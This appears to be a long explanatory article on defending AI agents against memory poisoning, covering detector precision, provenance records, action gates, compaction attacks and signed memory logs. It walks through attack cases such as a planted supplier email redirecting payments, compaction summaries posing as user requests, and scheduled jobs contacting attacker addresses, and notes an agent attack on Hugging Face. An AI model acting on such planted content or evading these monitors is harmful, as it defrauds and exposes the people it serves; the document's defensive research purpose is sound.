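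This matches the maximum precision of 3.85% that Leong reports for a prevalence of 1%. It means about 25 false alerts for each real one. (Leong gives 26, but that is the total number of alerts per real one.) The 3.85% is a maximum only for the false positive rates in the study, and it uses the lowest of them. At a false positive rate of 57.6%, precision drops to 1.7%. A company whose model never reads its memory before harmless actions would get higher precision. If only one session in a thousand contains an attack, precision is 0.4% even at the lowest false positive rate in the study.

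At 1% prevalence, the false positive rate would have to be about 1% for half of the alerts to be real. None of the detectors Leong tested comes close to that. A detector that also read the content of memories and messages might, but Leong didn't test one.

An earlier version of the paper recommended using the detector as a first filter, followed by a recipient check. Leong has withdrawn that advice because the 45% result comes from exactly this combination. The detector also caught 0 of 38 attacks when the memory tool had an unfamiliar name, and 33 of 38 once someone had specified which tool was which. A SIEM rule that refers to tools by name would have the same weakness whenever a developer renamed one.

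### Recording the runtime's own retrievals

A good way to address the problem of implicit retrieval is for the runtime to log what it retrieves. Leong points out that OpenTelemetry, a widely used open standard for monitoring software, already has conventions for this, which treat retrievals and memory operations as separate types of event from tool calls. A company that follows them would get a record each time the runtime put an entry in the model's context. However, the log would also be a new store of sensitive data, because it may show what the agent read in every session.

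This fixes the blind spot, and any company that wants to investigate incidents should probably do it. But it only moves an agent from the right-hand column of the table of writes and retrievals to the left-hand column, where the false alarms are. It may even add more false alarms. If a runtime loads memory at the start of every session, every action follows a retrieval, so a rule that flags that sequence would flag every action.

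A log also shows the order of events without showing which ones caused which. In Leong's terms, it contains the nodes of the graph but not the edges. In 12 of 40 successful attacks where the runtime had supplied the attacker's address, the agent also looked something up in its memory before sending the email. Those lookups were mostly of harmless, unrelated facts, but the log shows a retrieval followed by a send, just as it would if the agent had fetched the address from memory.

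If a logged event also included the identifier and content of the retrieved entry, an analyst could see that the payment followed the retrieval of an entry with the new account number. This would be true in both columns of the supplier example.

### Blaming the model

Ambiguous logs also make it harder for a company to find out why its agent misbehaved. Ahad and colleagues, whose planted policy documents made agents put prohibited identifiers in reports, argue that the company will tend to blame the model. It will then retrain the model and leave the poisoned entry in place, so the problem will come back.

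They support this with a theorem that, for any sequence of session logs L₁, …, L_T from an agent whose memory contains a poisoned entry m*, a misaligned agent with a clean memory could have produced an identical sequence. Here, "misaligned" means that training has left the agent inclined to do the harmful thing on its own.

The proof constructs such an agent by replacing m* with harmless filler that the memory search is supposed to return at the same ranks. It then assumes that someone has trained the model to include the prohibited identifier exactly as often as the poisoned agent did. Both agents produce the same outputs at the same rates, and the safety classifiers pass everything from both. Ahad and colleagues conclude that no audit of the model can distinguish the two agents.

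For a log that lists only operations, outputs and alerts, this is right, and it is the supplier table again with a different innocent explanation. But the paper's own definition of a session log includes the text that the agent retrieved, and the filler is a different text from m*. The logs are identical only if they leave out the contents of memory or if nobody compares them. (The proof also picks filler whose embedding, the list of numbers that represents its meaning, has the same length as that of m*. This doesn't guarantee the same rank, because similarity search depends mainly on the embedding's direction. A more careful choice of filler could probably repair that step.)

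A log that also kept the agent's written reasoning would usually have shown an investigator which document to look at. In 59 of the 65 cases where the planted document had an effect, the reasoning cited it as the authority for including the identifier. The investigator would still need a record of the document's origin to find out whether the company had really issued it.

The theorem is also weaker than the paper needs. It shows that a misaligned model could have produced the log, not that this is a likely explanation. The proof compares only logs, so it doesn't support the claim that red-teaming (deliberately testing a model for bad behaviour) can't tell the two agents apart. A model that misbehaves on its own will keep doing so with an empty memory, while one that was following a planted document will normally stop. Ahad and colleagues rely on this difference when they measure the harm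 from each document by running the agents with and without it. The same kind of comparison can identify the memory entry that caused the misbehaviour.

They also tested what existing tools conclude. Who&When, a benchmark from 2025, comes with three methods that use a language model to work out which agent in a team caused a failure, and at which step. Ahad and colleagues applied all three to 64 failures that they knew a planted document had caused:

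| Method | Blamed the model | Blamed memory | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the whole log at once | 32 | 32 | 0 |
| Narrows the log down by halves | 64 | 0 | 0 |
| Goes through the log step by step | 0 | 0 | 64 |

The paper's abstract mentions only the method that attributed all 64 cases to the model. A company that relied on this method would have retrained its model unnecessarily. But another method got half the cases right, which is about what guessing between two answers would achieve, and the third gave no definite answer. The methods were also designed for a different task, which is to name an agent and a step. The test is good evidence that such tools can mislead an investigation, but weak evidence for the theorem, because a tool may fail even when the log contains the answer.

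### Looking across sessions

A planted memory enters in one session and causes harm in another, so a detector that connects sessions might catch attacks that a detector limited to single sessions would miss. Azarafrooz built a benchmark, CSTM-Bench, to test such detectors. These detectors read the messages that users send to agents, not logs of memory operations, so the results are only indirect evidence about detecting poisoned memories.

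Azarafrooz has a theoretical reason for reading messages instead of logs. Write G for the attacker's goal, T for the incoming text and L for the log. If the goal can affect the log only by way of the text, then a result called the data processing inequality gives

I(G; T) ≥ I(G; L)

where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The log can't reveal more about the attacker's goal than the text does. This is correct, but it doesn't mean that the text reveals enough. If the supplier's email and the attacker's have the same wording, T doesn't distinguish them either. The inequality also stops applying if the log contains something about the sender that is not in the text, which is what a record of origin would add.

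The benchmark has 54 scenarios, each spanning multiple sessions. In 26 of them, an attack builds up gradually. Another 14 contain ordinary work, and the remaining 14 contain harmless work that resembles an attack, such as a long run of routine approvals followed by one more request. In a second version of the benchmark, a language model reworded the attack messages until a judge reading one session at a time stopped flagging them, or until the model ran out of attempts. The harmless scenarios are the same in both versions.

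| Detector | Attacks caught, original wording | Attacks caught, reworded | Ordinary work flagged | Attack-like work flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges each session separately | 26 of 26 | 14 of 26 | 3 of 14 | 9 of 14 |
| Reads all messages at once | 23 of 26 | 13 of 26 | 0 of 14 | 7 of 14 |
| Reads a selection of up to 50 items | 25 of 26 | 19 of 26 | 0 of 14 | 3 of 14 |

All three detectors used the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. Giving it every message didn't help it find the reworded attacks, even though the messages fit easily into its context. Selecting the most suspicious items first did help, and it also reduced false alarms. The first detector's drop from 26 to 14 is partly a result of the test's design, because the attacks were reworded to evade that detector's judge.

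The results are only a rough guide because there were so few scenarios. Three false alarms in 14 are compatible with a true false-alarm rate from about 8% to 48%. Azarafrooz also used first-draft prompts and warns against reading the scores as rates for real traffic.

Still, the precision formula gives a rough idea of how well the best of these detectors might do. Suppose that one harmless case in ten looks as much like an attack as the harmless cases in the benchmark do, and that the rest never cause an alarm. The false positive rate would then be about 2%. If attacks made up 1% of cases, roughly one alert in four would be real. The detector would also miss about a quarter of the reworded attacks.

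## Why is it not enough to watch the agent and check its actions separately?

Most companies that run agents log what the agents do and also use a gate, a runtime check that can block a consequential action, such as a payment, a deletion or sending data, before it runs. Usually, the gate checks each action separately and shares no information with the logging system. Both can work as intended while a poisoned memory leads to a fraudulent payment.

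### A gate for each action

Fatmi (2026), in *Faramesh*, describes a gate of this kind, developed by Fatmi's own company. When an agent proposes an action, the gate puts the proposal into a standard form, so that requests differing only in layout count as the same action. It then computes

d = f(A, P, S)

where A is the standardised action, P is the company's policy and S is the state of the system at that moment. The decision d is to permit the action, refuse it or hold it for a person to approve. The same inputs always give the same decision, and any failure in the gate means that the action does not run. On one computer, the median decision took about 2.2 milliseconds.

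Fatmi treats logging separately because a log describes effects that have already happened. The agent's reasoning is explicitly out of scope. This division of labour is sensible for a single action, because whether a refund exceeds the limit doesn't depend on what led the agent to propose it.

But the design depends on the unstated assumption that the agent's later decisions don't use what it records. If that were true, the gate could judge each action alone, because a permitted action would have its full effect immediately.

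Agent memory breaks this assumption because events in one session become part of the context for the next. According to *Memorix* (2026), agents also leave behind intermediate results, tool outputs and copies of files they have read, and later sessions often read these again. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026), which compares agents to operating systems, finds that nothing checks an agent's persistent notes when the agent creates them, and that later sessions load them as instructions.

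A write to memory can act as an instruction that the agent follows later. But a gate that checks each action separately treats it as harmless internal storage, because the write moves no money and sends no data outside the company.

### From the email to the payment

With the planted supplier email, for example, the recorder and the gate both let the agent continue at each step, with good reason.

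| Step | What the recorder logs | What the gate checks | Why both let it pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent reads the email about the new account | A call to the mail tool, perhaps with the sender's address | Whether the agent may read this mailbox | The user asked for a summary of the mail |
| The agent saves the account number | A write to memory | At most, whether the agent may write to its own store | Agents are supposed to take notes |
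| Consolidation merges the note with an older entry | Perhaps a maintenance event | Nothing, because the agent has proposed no action | The runtime is tidying its own data |
| Weeks later, the runtime adds the merged entry to the context | Often nothing, because there is no tool call | Nothing, for the same reason as before | Looking up a supplier's details is normal |
| The agent pays the invoice | A call to the payment tool, with the amount and account | Whether the agent may pay invoices and the amount is within the limit | The user asked for this payment |

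When the email arrived, the runtime had the information that the account number came from outside the company. The gate needs that information when the agent tries to make the payment weeks later, but by then it has the number without its origin. The recorder may still have the original event, but the gate doesn't check the recorder.

A company could hold every payment to a new account for approval. That would hold this payment, but also payments to suppliers that really had changed banks. The approver would see only a familiar supplier, a plausible invoice and an account number. Without knowing where the number came from, they would have little reason to call the supplier.

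### A label that disappears with the session

FIDES, a system Costa, Köpf and colleagues described in 2025, already passes origin information to the gate. It labels messages and tool results for trustworthiness and confidentiality, carries the labels along as the agent combines data, and checks them before each tool call. But it keeps the labels in the runtime's working state, which disappears when the session ends.

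Ahad and colleagues tested FIDES on 22 of their planted policy documents, each with five models, for a total of 110 cases. FIDES blocked the attack in 108 cases during the session in which the document arrived, but in only nine during the following session, when the agent retrieved the document from the shared store.

Ahad and colleagues count the label as lost in 101 of the 110 cases, and the attack succeeded in every one of those. The other nine are not really successes for FIDES, because in those cases the document had no effect in either session. The stored copy had no label in any of the 110. (FIDES was not designed to protect stored memory, so this is a gap in its coverage and not a bug.)

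The repair stores the label with the entry. When someone uploads a document, the runtime marks it as external in the entry's metadata. When an agent later retrieves the entry, the runtime removes any instructions about which fields to include. This blocked 107 of the 110 attacks, or 98 of 101 excluding the nine harmless cases.

The label is necessary, but how the runtime uses it matters just as much. In 55 further trials in the same paper, the label survived every time. The defence stopped all 24 attacks on financial reports but only 14 of 31 on medical ones, where two models mostly kept including patient identifiers after the runtime had removed the instruction. Ahad and colleagues attribute this to clinical vocabulary in earlier outputs. Removing instructions also would not help with the supplier's email, because an account number is not an instruction, so the gate itself has to check the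 label in that case.

### Compaction

Content can also lose its origin within a single task, when compaction produces a summary that mixes the user's words with text from emails and web pages.

Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, studied how this affects Progent, a gate that takes its policy from the user's request. A model reads the latest user message and lists the tools and arguments the request needs, and ordinary software enforces the list. An instruction hidden in an email shouldn't be able to add a payment to that list, because the model reads only the user's message.

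This works only if the user wrote the latest user message. After compaction, two widely used coding agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, insert the model-written summary into the conversation as a user message. Fei and colleagues found this in all 1,108 automatic compactions they recorded in the two products.

In one example, a user asks a banking agent about spending in March, and a transaction record contains an instruction to pay an attacker. Progent refuses the transfer because answering the question doesn't require one. The conversation is then compacted, and the summary lists the refused transfer as an unfinished task. Progent treats the summary as the user's request and writes a new policy that permits one transfer, to the attacker's account.

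Fei and colleagues found that a summary's effect on the policy depended on whom the runtime presented as the summary's author. They gave the policy-writing model the same kind of summary either as a user message or as a tool result. When it was a user message, the model wrote a policy that named the attacker's account in 16 of 30 cases. When it was a tool result, it changed the policy in none of 28 cases.

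Newer models are good at flagging injected instructions when they write summaries. GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5 flagged them in 219 of the 220 summaries that kept the attacker's account or address. A test similar to the supplier example shows that they are much worse with plain data. The user gives the agent the landlord's account number and asks what a notice says. The attacker's notice states a different account number as fact. After compaction, the user asks the agent to pay this month's rent.

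The policy derived from the summary allowed payment to the attacker's account in 290 of 320 cases, or 91%. When GPT-5.5 wrote the policy, the figure was 59%. Policies derived from the user's own messages never allowed the payment. In a follow-up with 80 cases, an agent working under a policy derived from the summary actually paid the attacker in 33.

A better summary can't fully solve this, and Fei and colleagues prove a limit. Take any system π that sees only text, with no separate record of who wrote it. Let p_L be the probability that π allows payment to an account in a legitimate record, and p_A the same probability for a forged one. Then

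p_L(π) − p_A(π) ≤ TV(P_L, P_A)

P_L and P_A are the probability distributions of the text in the two cases, and TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. The bound holds because the system's chance of allowing the payment depends only on the text, so its average chance can't differ between the two cases by more than TV. If the distance is 0.1, a system that honours 95% of genuine notices must also honour at least 85% of forged ones. A distance of zero is the text scanner's case, where identical texts have to get the same verdict.

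With the repair, the agent still works from the summary, but the gate gets the original user messages. The runtime attaches a cryptographic tag to each message when it arrives and carries the messages through compaction unchanged. Before a new policy is written, the gate checks that it has every message, in the original order. If a check fails, the policy permits nothing.

In 40 attacked runs with the summary as the user message and without this repair, seven attacks succeeded and the agent finished nine of the users' tasks. With the repair and the summary moved to a tool result, no attack succeeded and the agent finished 19 tasks. Moving the summary without authenticating anything did almost as well in these runs, with no successful attacks and 18 finished tasks, but it leaves the gate with only the latest message. In the rent test, "pay this month's rent" on its own led to a policy that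 allowed payment to anyone.

The failure also depends on how Fei and colleagues configured Progent. Progent normally writes one policy per session, which a later summary can't affect. They had it write a new policy for each request, because agents under a fixed policy completed the user's second task in only 7 of 60 sessions, compared with 41 under a renewed one. That seems reasonable for long-running agents, but the results don't apply to Progent's default configuration.

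The repair also protects only values the user states. Someone who asks the agent to "pay the supplier's latest invoice" hasn't stated an account, so the account number has to come from memory or a document. Fei and colleagues acknowledge that their limit still applies to such values until the runtime can authenticate the document's source.

### Agents that never log off

The problem is broader for agents that run continuously on their owner's computer. *Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) examines OpenClaw and Hermes Agent, which combine messaging, long-term memory, scheduled jobs, command-line access and skills the agent writes for itself, all operating under the owner's identity. A stranger's content can enter through one of these, persist as a memory, a skill or a scheduled job, and take effect later through another.

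In the main example, an email recommends a daily check and includes an attacker's web address. The agent saves a summary of the email to memory. Days later, the owner asks the agent to set up the check from that email, and the agent schedules a job that contacts the attacker's address. OpenClaw lets only the owner schedule jobs, but this does not prevent the attack, because the owner did ask for the job. Security researchers call such an agent a confused deputy, meaning a program with legitimate authority that someone else uses for their own purposes.

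Maloyan and Namiot tried part of this on an unnamed frontier model. They gave it the remembered note, the owner's request and OpenClaw's standard warning about outside content. In 19 of 20 attempts, the model proposed a job with the attacker's address. This was a quick probe, and they had not yet carried out the full evaluation of attacks and defences for which they had registered a plan.

Their proposed gate covers any operation whose effect leaves the agent's process, outlasts the session or changes something that others will later read. Installing a skill therefore needs the same kind of check as sending a message. (A memory write would seem to qualify too, but their list of gated operations omits it. The runtime records where the memory came from and lets the write through.)

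For each such action α, the runtime collects the sources of everything in the model's context that could have contributed to it. Call this set Π_α, and let T be the set of sources that the owner trusts. Leaving aside some checks for missing records, the gate allows the action only if

Π_α ⊆ T, or the owner has approved exactly this action.

For the supplier payment, Π_α contains the user and the outside sender of the email. The sender is not in T, so the gate blocks the payment unless the user approves it. Unlike the labels in FIDES, these sources stay attached to a memory when the agent writes it and retrieves it in a later session.

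The rule is strict because one untrusted email in the context affects every later action in that session. Nobody has measured how much ordinary work the rule would interrupt. Maloyan and Namiot prove that the gate enforces the rule if the runtime meets seven conditions. One condition is that every read and write passes through a point where the runtime can record it. Their code so far covers five of the ten kinds of point.

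### Recording every transfer

A gate can read an origin only if the runtime has kept it each time the content moved. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, list the places where this can go wrong. They divide an agent's state into four stores, which are the working context, the history of the session, persistent memory and the outside environment. Eight kinds of transfer move content between these stores or pass it on:

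- observation, when the agent reads something from the environment
- context assembly, when the runtime loads rules and memories
- compaction
- memory writes
- consolidation
- actions
- rollback, when the runtime restores an earlier state
- delegation to another agent

At each transfer, the runtime records the input, the output, and the sources and labels of both. An investigator could then trace the supplier payment back to the merged entry, from there to the agent's first note, and from the note to the email. A gate could follow the same links before the payment is made. Shah and Kathrotia intend the records for both uses.

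*Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (2026) gives an example of such a trace across sessions. An attacker disguises a command that deletes the agent's workspace as a maintenance rule and gets the agent to remember it. The audit starts from the later deletion, finds the same command in a retrieved memory, and follows it back to the outside text. This explains the incident well, but in the example the audit happens after the files have been deleted.

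Shah and Kathrotia tested their records on 240 simulated runs, half of them with an inserted fault. A log of tool calls revealed 16.7% of the faults, and the full transfer records revealed 98.3%, with no false alarms. Without the links between pieces of content, they could trace only 48.3% of the faults to the right step, down from 98.3%.

These figures show that the missing information matters, but they probably overstate how well the method works. The researchers tested six kinds of fault, with 20 runs of each, and chose the faults to match the transfers their method records. A tool-call log would score 16.7% by catching one kind every time and missing the other five. The results don't show how often the records would expose a real attacker.

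Recording takes little time or storage. The median delay was between 12 and 82 microseconds per transfer, and the average record took up 524 bytes. These figures exclude checks that need a language model, such as whether a summary has kept the user's restrictions in different words. Those checks take more computation.

### Keeping the metadata out of the agent's reach

An origin record is of little use if the agent can rewrite it. Since October 2026, OpenAI's Guardian, the component that reviews Codex's actions, has attributed summaries to the assistant instead of the user. Fei and colleagues built their own version of this filter and compared it with their more complex repair, which uses cryptographic tags. The filter worked as well as the tags while everything stayed inside one running program, but it accepted false user messages when the records passed through a file that the agent could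 edit, which is how agent memory is often stored.

*The Importance of Out-of-Band Metadata for Safe Autonomous Agents* (Akidau, Rockwood and colleagues, 2026) describes a design by the data company Redpanda that avoids this. Identity, policies and audit records travel through the surrounding infrastructure, where the agent can neither read nor change them. In the demonstration, an agent that manages investments asks for a client's holdings without saying which client. A gateway adds the client's identity from the agent's credentials, so a confused or manipulated agent can't request another client's holdings.

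The paper presents a demonstration but no measurements. In one example, the infrastructure sends trades above a threshold value to a person for approval. Akidau and colleagues say that a compromised agent can't avoid this by misreporting a trade's value, but they also describe the value compared with the threshold as the agent's estimate. Unless something recalculates the value from the order, an agent could apparently avoid approval by reporting a low figure. Origin labels have the same weakness if the agent supplies them, so the runtime has to set them based on the channel through which the content arrived.

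### Why the recorder should stay independent

There are good reasons to keep the gate and the recorder separate, even if the gate needs information that the recorder has. OpenAI's technical report on an attack by its agents on the AI platform Hugging Face lists as a lesson that controls for prevention, detection and mitigation must be independent of one another. If a single component both approved actions and kept the only record of them, a fault or an intruder in that component could remove both the protection and the evidence.

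An independent recorder that the agent can't edit is also useful when the gate works properly, because a user may approve a payment that turns out to be fraudulent, or a company may have trusted a source that it shouldn't have. Akidau and colleagues have the infrastructure collect its own transcripts so that an agent can't leave out what it did. Shah and Kathrotia add a fingerprint of the previous record to each new one, which makes later changes and deletions detectable.

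Fatmi keeps the gate simple for a different reason. A gate that tried to judge the agent's intentions could give different answers to the same request. Origin labels don't create that problem because they are stored values, like account balances. They can be part of S in Fatmi's formula, and the same inputs will still give the same decision.

So the gate and the recorder need to share origin information, but they can remain separate. When the supplier's email arrives, the runtime labels its content as coming from outside the company, and the label stays with the account number through the note and the merge. Before the payment, the gate reads the label and asks the user to confirm the account. If the user approves it and the supplier later complains that the money never came, the recorder still has the email, the entries that came from it and the approval.

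## What must the record of a memory's origin contain?

The gate can check where the agent got the supplier's new account only if the runtime made a usable record when the agent saved its note, weeks before the payment. The gate has no usable record if the write bypassed recording, if the runtime took the origin from the wrong place, or if the record has since changed or disappeared. Each failure leads to a requirement.

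### Five requirements

The runtime has to cover every write path. Dash and colleagues found four channels through which agents write to memory, and an agent that keeps notes in ordinary files can often edit those files directly. Developers can easily miss a path, so it helps to check again at retrieval. *Memlineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) describes a system that drops any retrieved entry without a valid signature from a known writer. Leong (2026), in *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, tested a similar check, which refused all 750 forged, altered, replayed and unsigned records before they reached a model. Leong notes that this test confirms the code works as intended but doesn't show whether it would withstand an attacker who adapts.

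The runtime also has to determine a memory's origin from the channel it came through, not from the text or the model, because an attacker can write that the user has confirmed something. Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, tested a defence that inferred each memory's origin from its wording. A strict version blocked every attack but also every legitimate action, and a lenient version let through 98% of the attacks. Shah and Kathrotia cite an earlier experiment in which one planted line of false provenance made a simple check miss most of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. Matching each tool result to the call that produced it prevented this.

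Every change to the record should leave evidence, including changes that don't affect the text or the label. *MutMem* (Saidi, 2026) describes a memory system that gives each entry a weight, which determines how often the entry is retrieved, and adjusts that weight according to how useful the entry has been. Someone who secretly lowered the weight of the supplier's old account number could make the agent less likely to retrieve it without editing the text, so the system signs every weight change.

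The record must stay with the entry across sessions and rewrites. FIDES did not meet this requirement because its labels disappeared when the session ended. According to a comparison in *Agent Zero Memory* (2026), Supermemory keeps the source passage and ByteRover keeps a record for each entry, but Mastra keeps no provenance once it has condensed its notes. A lost origin is hard to recover. When Xu and colleagues filtered memories that a model had already consolidated, looking for remaining signs of their source, attacks succeeded exactly as often as before.

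Finally, the record has to show deletions. Otherwise, someone could remove the entry with the old account number, and nobody would know that the new number had contradicted it.

### The record in MemLineage

Ouyang and Hou's system, MemLineage, has the most detailed record. Two of its fields are hashes, which are short fingerprints that software computes from data. If the data changes at all, so does the hash, and it is not feasible to find different data with the same hash.

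The table fills in the record for the agent's first note about the supplier.

| Field | What it holds | In the supplier note |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | A unique number for the entry | The note's own number |
| Content | The stored text | The supplier's future invoices are payable to the new account |
| Writer | The user, an agent, a tool or an outside party | The agent |
| Source hash | A hash of the original data | A hash of the email |
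| Context hash | A hash of the model's context at the time of writing | A hash of the prompt, including the user's request and the day's mail |
| Trust level | 0 (trusted), 1 (derived from trusted entries), 2 (derived from untrusted entries) or 3 (external) | 3 |
| Parents | The identifiers of the entries it draws on | The entry that holds the email |
| Weights | How strongly each parent influenced it, from 0 to 1 | 1 |
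| Time | The moment of writing, in nanoseconds | The day the email arrived |
| Nonce | 16 random bytes, so that no two records are identical | A new random value |
| Signature | The writer's signature over all the other fields | The agent's signature |

The agent is the note's writer, but the note inherits trust level 3 from the email. For this to work, the runtime must store the email as a separate entry, with the outside sender as its writer, so that the note has a parent to inherit from.

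The two hashes let an investigator who still has the email confirm that it is the one the agent read, but they don't contain the email or the prompt.

### Shorter records

Xu and colleagues' proposed system, PPMF, stores six fields: the content, the source, a trust level, a history of transformations, risk labels, and a flag for anything derived from outside content. For the supplier note, the source would be an email, the trust level would be external, and the flag would be set. The model may write a source into the content, but the gate uses only the fields that the platform fills in.

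TMA-NM, the system in Louck's *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, uses five: content, origin, scope, time of writing, and a class that determines whether the entry may inform an answer, support an action or do neither. The note would inherit the email's untrusted origin, so it could not support a payment by itself. (Both systems rank sources by authority.)

*Agent Zero Memory* attaches just three things to an item: its origin, a creation time that cannot change, and a pointer to the evidence behind it.

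These records differ in whether a gate or an investigator can use them. TMA-NM's record has a label that a gate can compare with a rule, but no field that would lead an investigator to the email. The pointer in *Agent Zero Memory* does lead there, but that record has no trust level for a gate to use. MemLineage's record has both, so it is longer. In *PerMIT* (2026), each stored block also lists the tools that may use it, which the others leave to the gate's policy. Until someone endorses content from an untrusted source, the agent sees only an opaque reference to it, so it can't reword that content.

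### What signatures, encodings and logs prove

The writer creates a digital signature with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. A valid signature proves that somebody with the private key signed exactly these bytes. If an intruder later changes the account number or the trust level in the stored note, the signature no longer matches.

A signature covers bytes, and software can encode the same record in several ways, for example with the fields in a different order. Two different records might also produce the same bytes. If a program joined two fields without marking where the first ends, "12" followed by "3" would look the same as "1" followed by "23", and one signature would fit both. A canonical encoding is a set of rules that gives each record exactly one form. It proves nothing by itself, but without it a signature may not show which record the writer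 signed.

A signature also can't reveal that an entry is missing. For that, MemLineage uses an append-only Merkle log, which combines the hashes of all entries into a single hash called the root. With four entries whose hashes are a, b, c and d, and a hash function H, the root is

root = H( H(a, b), H(c, d) )

Changing or removing any entry changes the root. To prove that the third entry is in the log, the runtime supplies d and H(a, b). Anyone can combine these with c and check that the result is the root. The proof grows slowly with the log and needs only about 20 hashes for a million entries. A second kind of proof shows that a newer log still contains everything in an older one, in the same order. *Right to History* (2026) notes that Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs, already protects billions of website certificates in this way.

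These proofs depend on someone keeping an old root where an intruder can't change it. If the only copy is on the machine that holds the log, an intruder with full control of that machine can build a new log with a new root. MemLineage keeps its root on the machine that runs the agent, and its threat model excludes an attacker who controls that machine.

To delete an entry, MemLineage adds a tombstone, a log record that names the deleted entry and gives the reason. The original hash stays in the log, so an auditor can prove that the deletion happened.

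All of this assumes that the private keys stay secret. Ouyang and Hou leave them with the user, the agent, or the host program acting for the agent. Secrecy is hard to guarantee when an agent has command-line access to its owner's computer, because hostile text might get the agent to read the key file. It would be safer for a separate program to hold the keys. The list of public keys also needs protection. Ouyang and Hou say that mistakes in early development led them to reject duplicate registrations and to make replacing a key a separate operation. Without those rules, someone could attach an attacker's key to an existing writer's name.

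Even if the keys are safe, signatures reveal changes but don't prevent them. Saidi notes that a database administrator with full rights can still rewrite the storage.

### What recording costs

The reported times are short, although they measure different operations.

| System | Operation | Time |
|---|---|---|
| MemLineage | Write, sign and log one entry | 0.214 ms |
| MemLineage | Check and label eight retrieved entries | 0.718 ms |
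| Shah and Kathrotia | Record one memory write | 0.015 ms |
| PPMF | Extra time per task, including the gate | 0.147 ms |
| TMA-NM | Decide on one action | 0.0013 ms |
| MutMem | Sign and store one change of weight | 4.9 ms |

A call to a language model usually takes hundreds of milliseconds or more, so users would not notice any of these delays. The records also take little storage. Saidi's record of a change takes 966 bytes, nearly twice the size of Shah and Kathrotia's average record.

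MemLineage's proofs could become slow to produce as the log grows, however. Producing one took 16 microseconds with 16 entries in the log and 299 microseconds with 256. That 18-fold increase is roughly in line with the number of entries, which suggests that the program recomputes the whole tree each time. Ouyang and Hou attribute the increase to the extra levels of the tree, but the number of levels only doubles, from four to eight. At that rate, a proof from a log of 100,000 entries would take more than a tenth of a second. Storing the intermediate hashes should fix this.

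### A valid signature on a planted account number

Like the fingerprints in OWASP's Agent Memory Guard, signatures and logs don't show whether a memory is true. Saidi notes that "a false claim can be correctly signed", so the supplier note passes every check even if an attacker wrote the email.

Ouyang and Hou simulated a similar case in two sessions. In the first, an agent read a vendor's document from outside the company and saved a summary, which the system signed as the user. In the second, the agent retrieved only the summary and tried to send an email. A defence with signatures and a log but no record of parents treated the summary as trusted and let the email go out. (The same defence failed against two of the three attacks in their main test.) When the system recorded the document as the summary's parent, the summary counted as external and the gate blocked the email. The simulation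 is scripted, so it illustrates the mechanism but doesn't measure how often real agents would fail.

A signature is therefore useful mainly for protecting the other fields. It stops an intruder from changing a 3 to a 0, but only if the runtime wrote the 3 in the first place.

### What vendors advise

Two companies that sell agent memory have published advice on protecting it. Both recommend their own products, and neither reports tests of how well the advice works.

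*AGENTSEC01-BP01 Implement memory isolation and integrity controls*, from Amazon Web Services, recommends dividing memory into partitions, for example one per user, and giving each agent access only to those it needs. For sensitive records, it also recommends an HMAC, a tag computed from the record and a secret key. The runtime computes the tag when it writes the record and checks it on every read. Unlike a digital signature, an HMAC uses the same key to create and check tags, so any program that can check a tag can also forge one.

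Zep's *Defending Agent Memory Against Poisoning* covers origin in more detail. The model may propose a memory, but application code controls whether it is stored, and all writes go through a single path. The application labels the source according to how the content arrived, and Zep copies that label to every fact and summary derived from the content. Zep also records two times for each fact, when it became true according to the source and when the system received it. An attacker can put a late date in an email to make a false account number look like the newest one, but this doesn't change the recorded time of arrival.

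| Requirement | AWS | Zep |
|---|---|---|
| Covers every write path | Partly: limits where each agent can write | Yes, if the application has only one path |
| Takes the origin from the channel | No | Yes |
| Reveals changes | Yes, with HMACs | Partly: access controls and logs, but no signatures |
| Stays with the entry | The HMAC does, but it contains no origin | Yes, including through summaries |
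| Deletion leaves a trace | Consolidation marks outdated records as invalid and keeps them | Contradicted facts stay; the Enterprise plan logs deletion requests |

AWS claims that checking integrity on reads "catches poisoning attempts before affected data influences decisions", but this check would not catch the supplier email, because the runtime would compute a valid HMAC for the agent's note. Zep's approach would label the note correctly, but anyone with permission to update the labels could change them. A company could combine the two by including Zep's kind of label in the data that the HMAC covers.

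### Wrong labels and missing ones

Every guarantee in Louck's paper depends on the runtime labelling each write correctly. Louck suggests authenticated connections and signed tool responses, so that an attacker can't pose as a trusted tool. This doesn't help if the attacker takes over the tool itself, because its output will still be labelled as trusted.

A label can also be wrong even without a break-in. The connection to the company's mail tool may be secure, but anyone can send the emails it delivers, so the runtime has to label them by sender rather than by tool. The "Summarize with AI" links that Microsoft found are harder to label correctly, because the runtime would have to record that a link, not the user, had filled in the input box.

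Xu and colleagues measured how many attacks get through when some labels are wrong. Relabelling 10% of the sources as user history let no attacks through, because risky actions also required a recorded confirmation from the user. Forging 10% of the confirmations let through 8.8% of attacks, and marking 10% of risky actions as harmless reading let through 11.2%. So the runtime has to protect every label that the gate uses, including those that don't describe origin.

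A system must decide whether to trust a memory that has no provenance. PPMF treats the source as unknown and refuses to base risky actions on the memory. With 20% of the provenance missing, no attacks succeeded, but the share of legitimate actions that went through fell from 100% to 81%. MemLineage normally does the opposite and trusts a derived entry if it finds no parent with enough influence. When Ouyang and Hou simulated an agent that left out the untrusted parent, the hostile action went ahead. A stricter setting stops this, but it also blocks an email that the user had asked for in a stored note. A company that adds provenance to an existing agent will face this choice immediately, because none of the agent's old memories will have a record.

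### Privacy and retention

Recording a memory's origin can require a company to keep personal data for longer than it otherwise would. Shah and Kathrotia say the company has to keep any part of a conversation that has gone into a memory for as long as the memory exists, or the links between sessions will point to text that is gone. The source hash in MemLineage also depends on the company keeping the source. If the company deletes old emails after a year and the agent still has the account number, nobody can check which email it came from.

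A hash doesn't always hide the value it was computed from. Someone who obtains the hash of an eight-digit account number can quickly find the number by trying all 100 million possibilities. For identifiers in the log, Shah and Kathrotia recommend keyed hashes, which an outsider can't check guesses against without the key. They recommend keeping any full text in a separate store that is encrypted or has restricted access.

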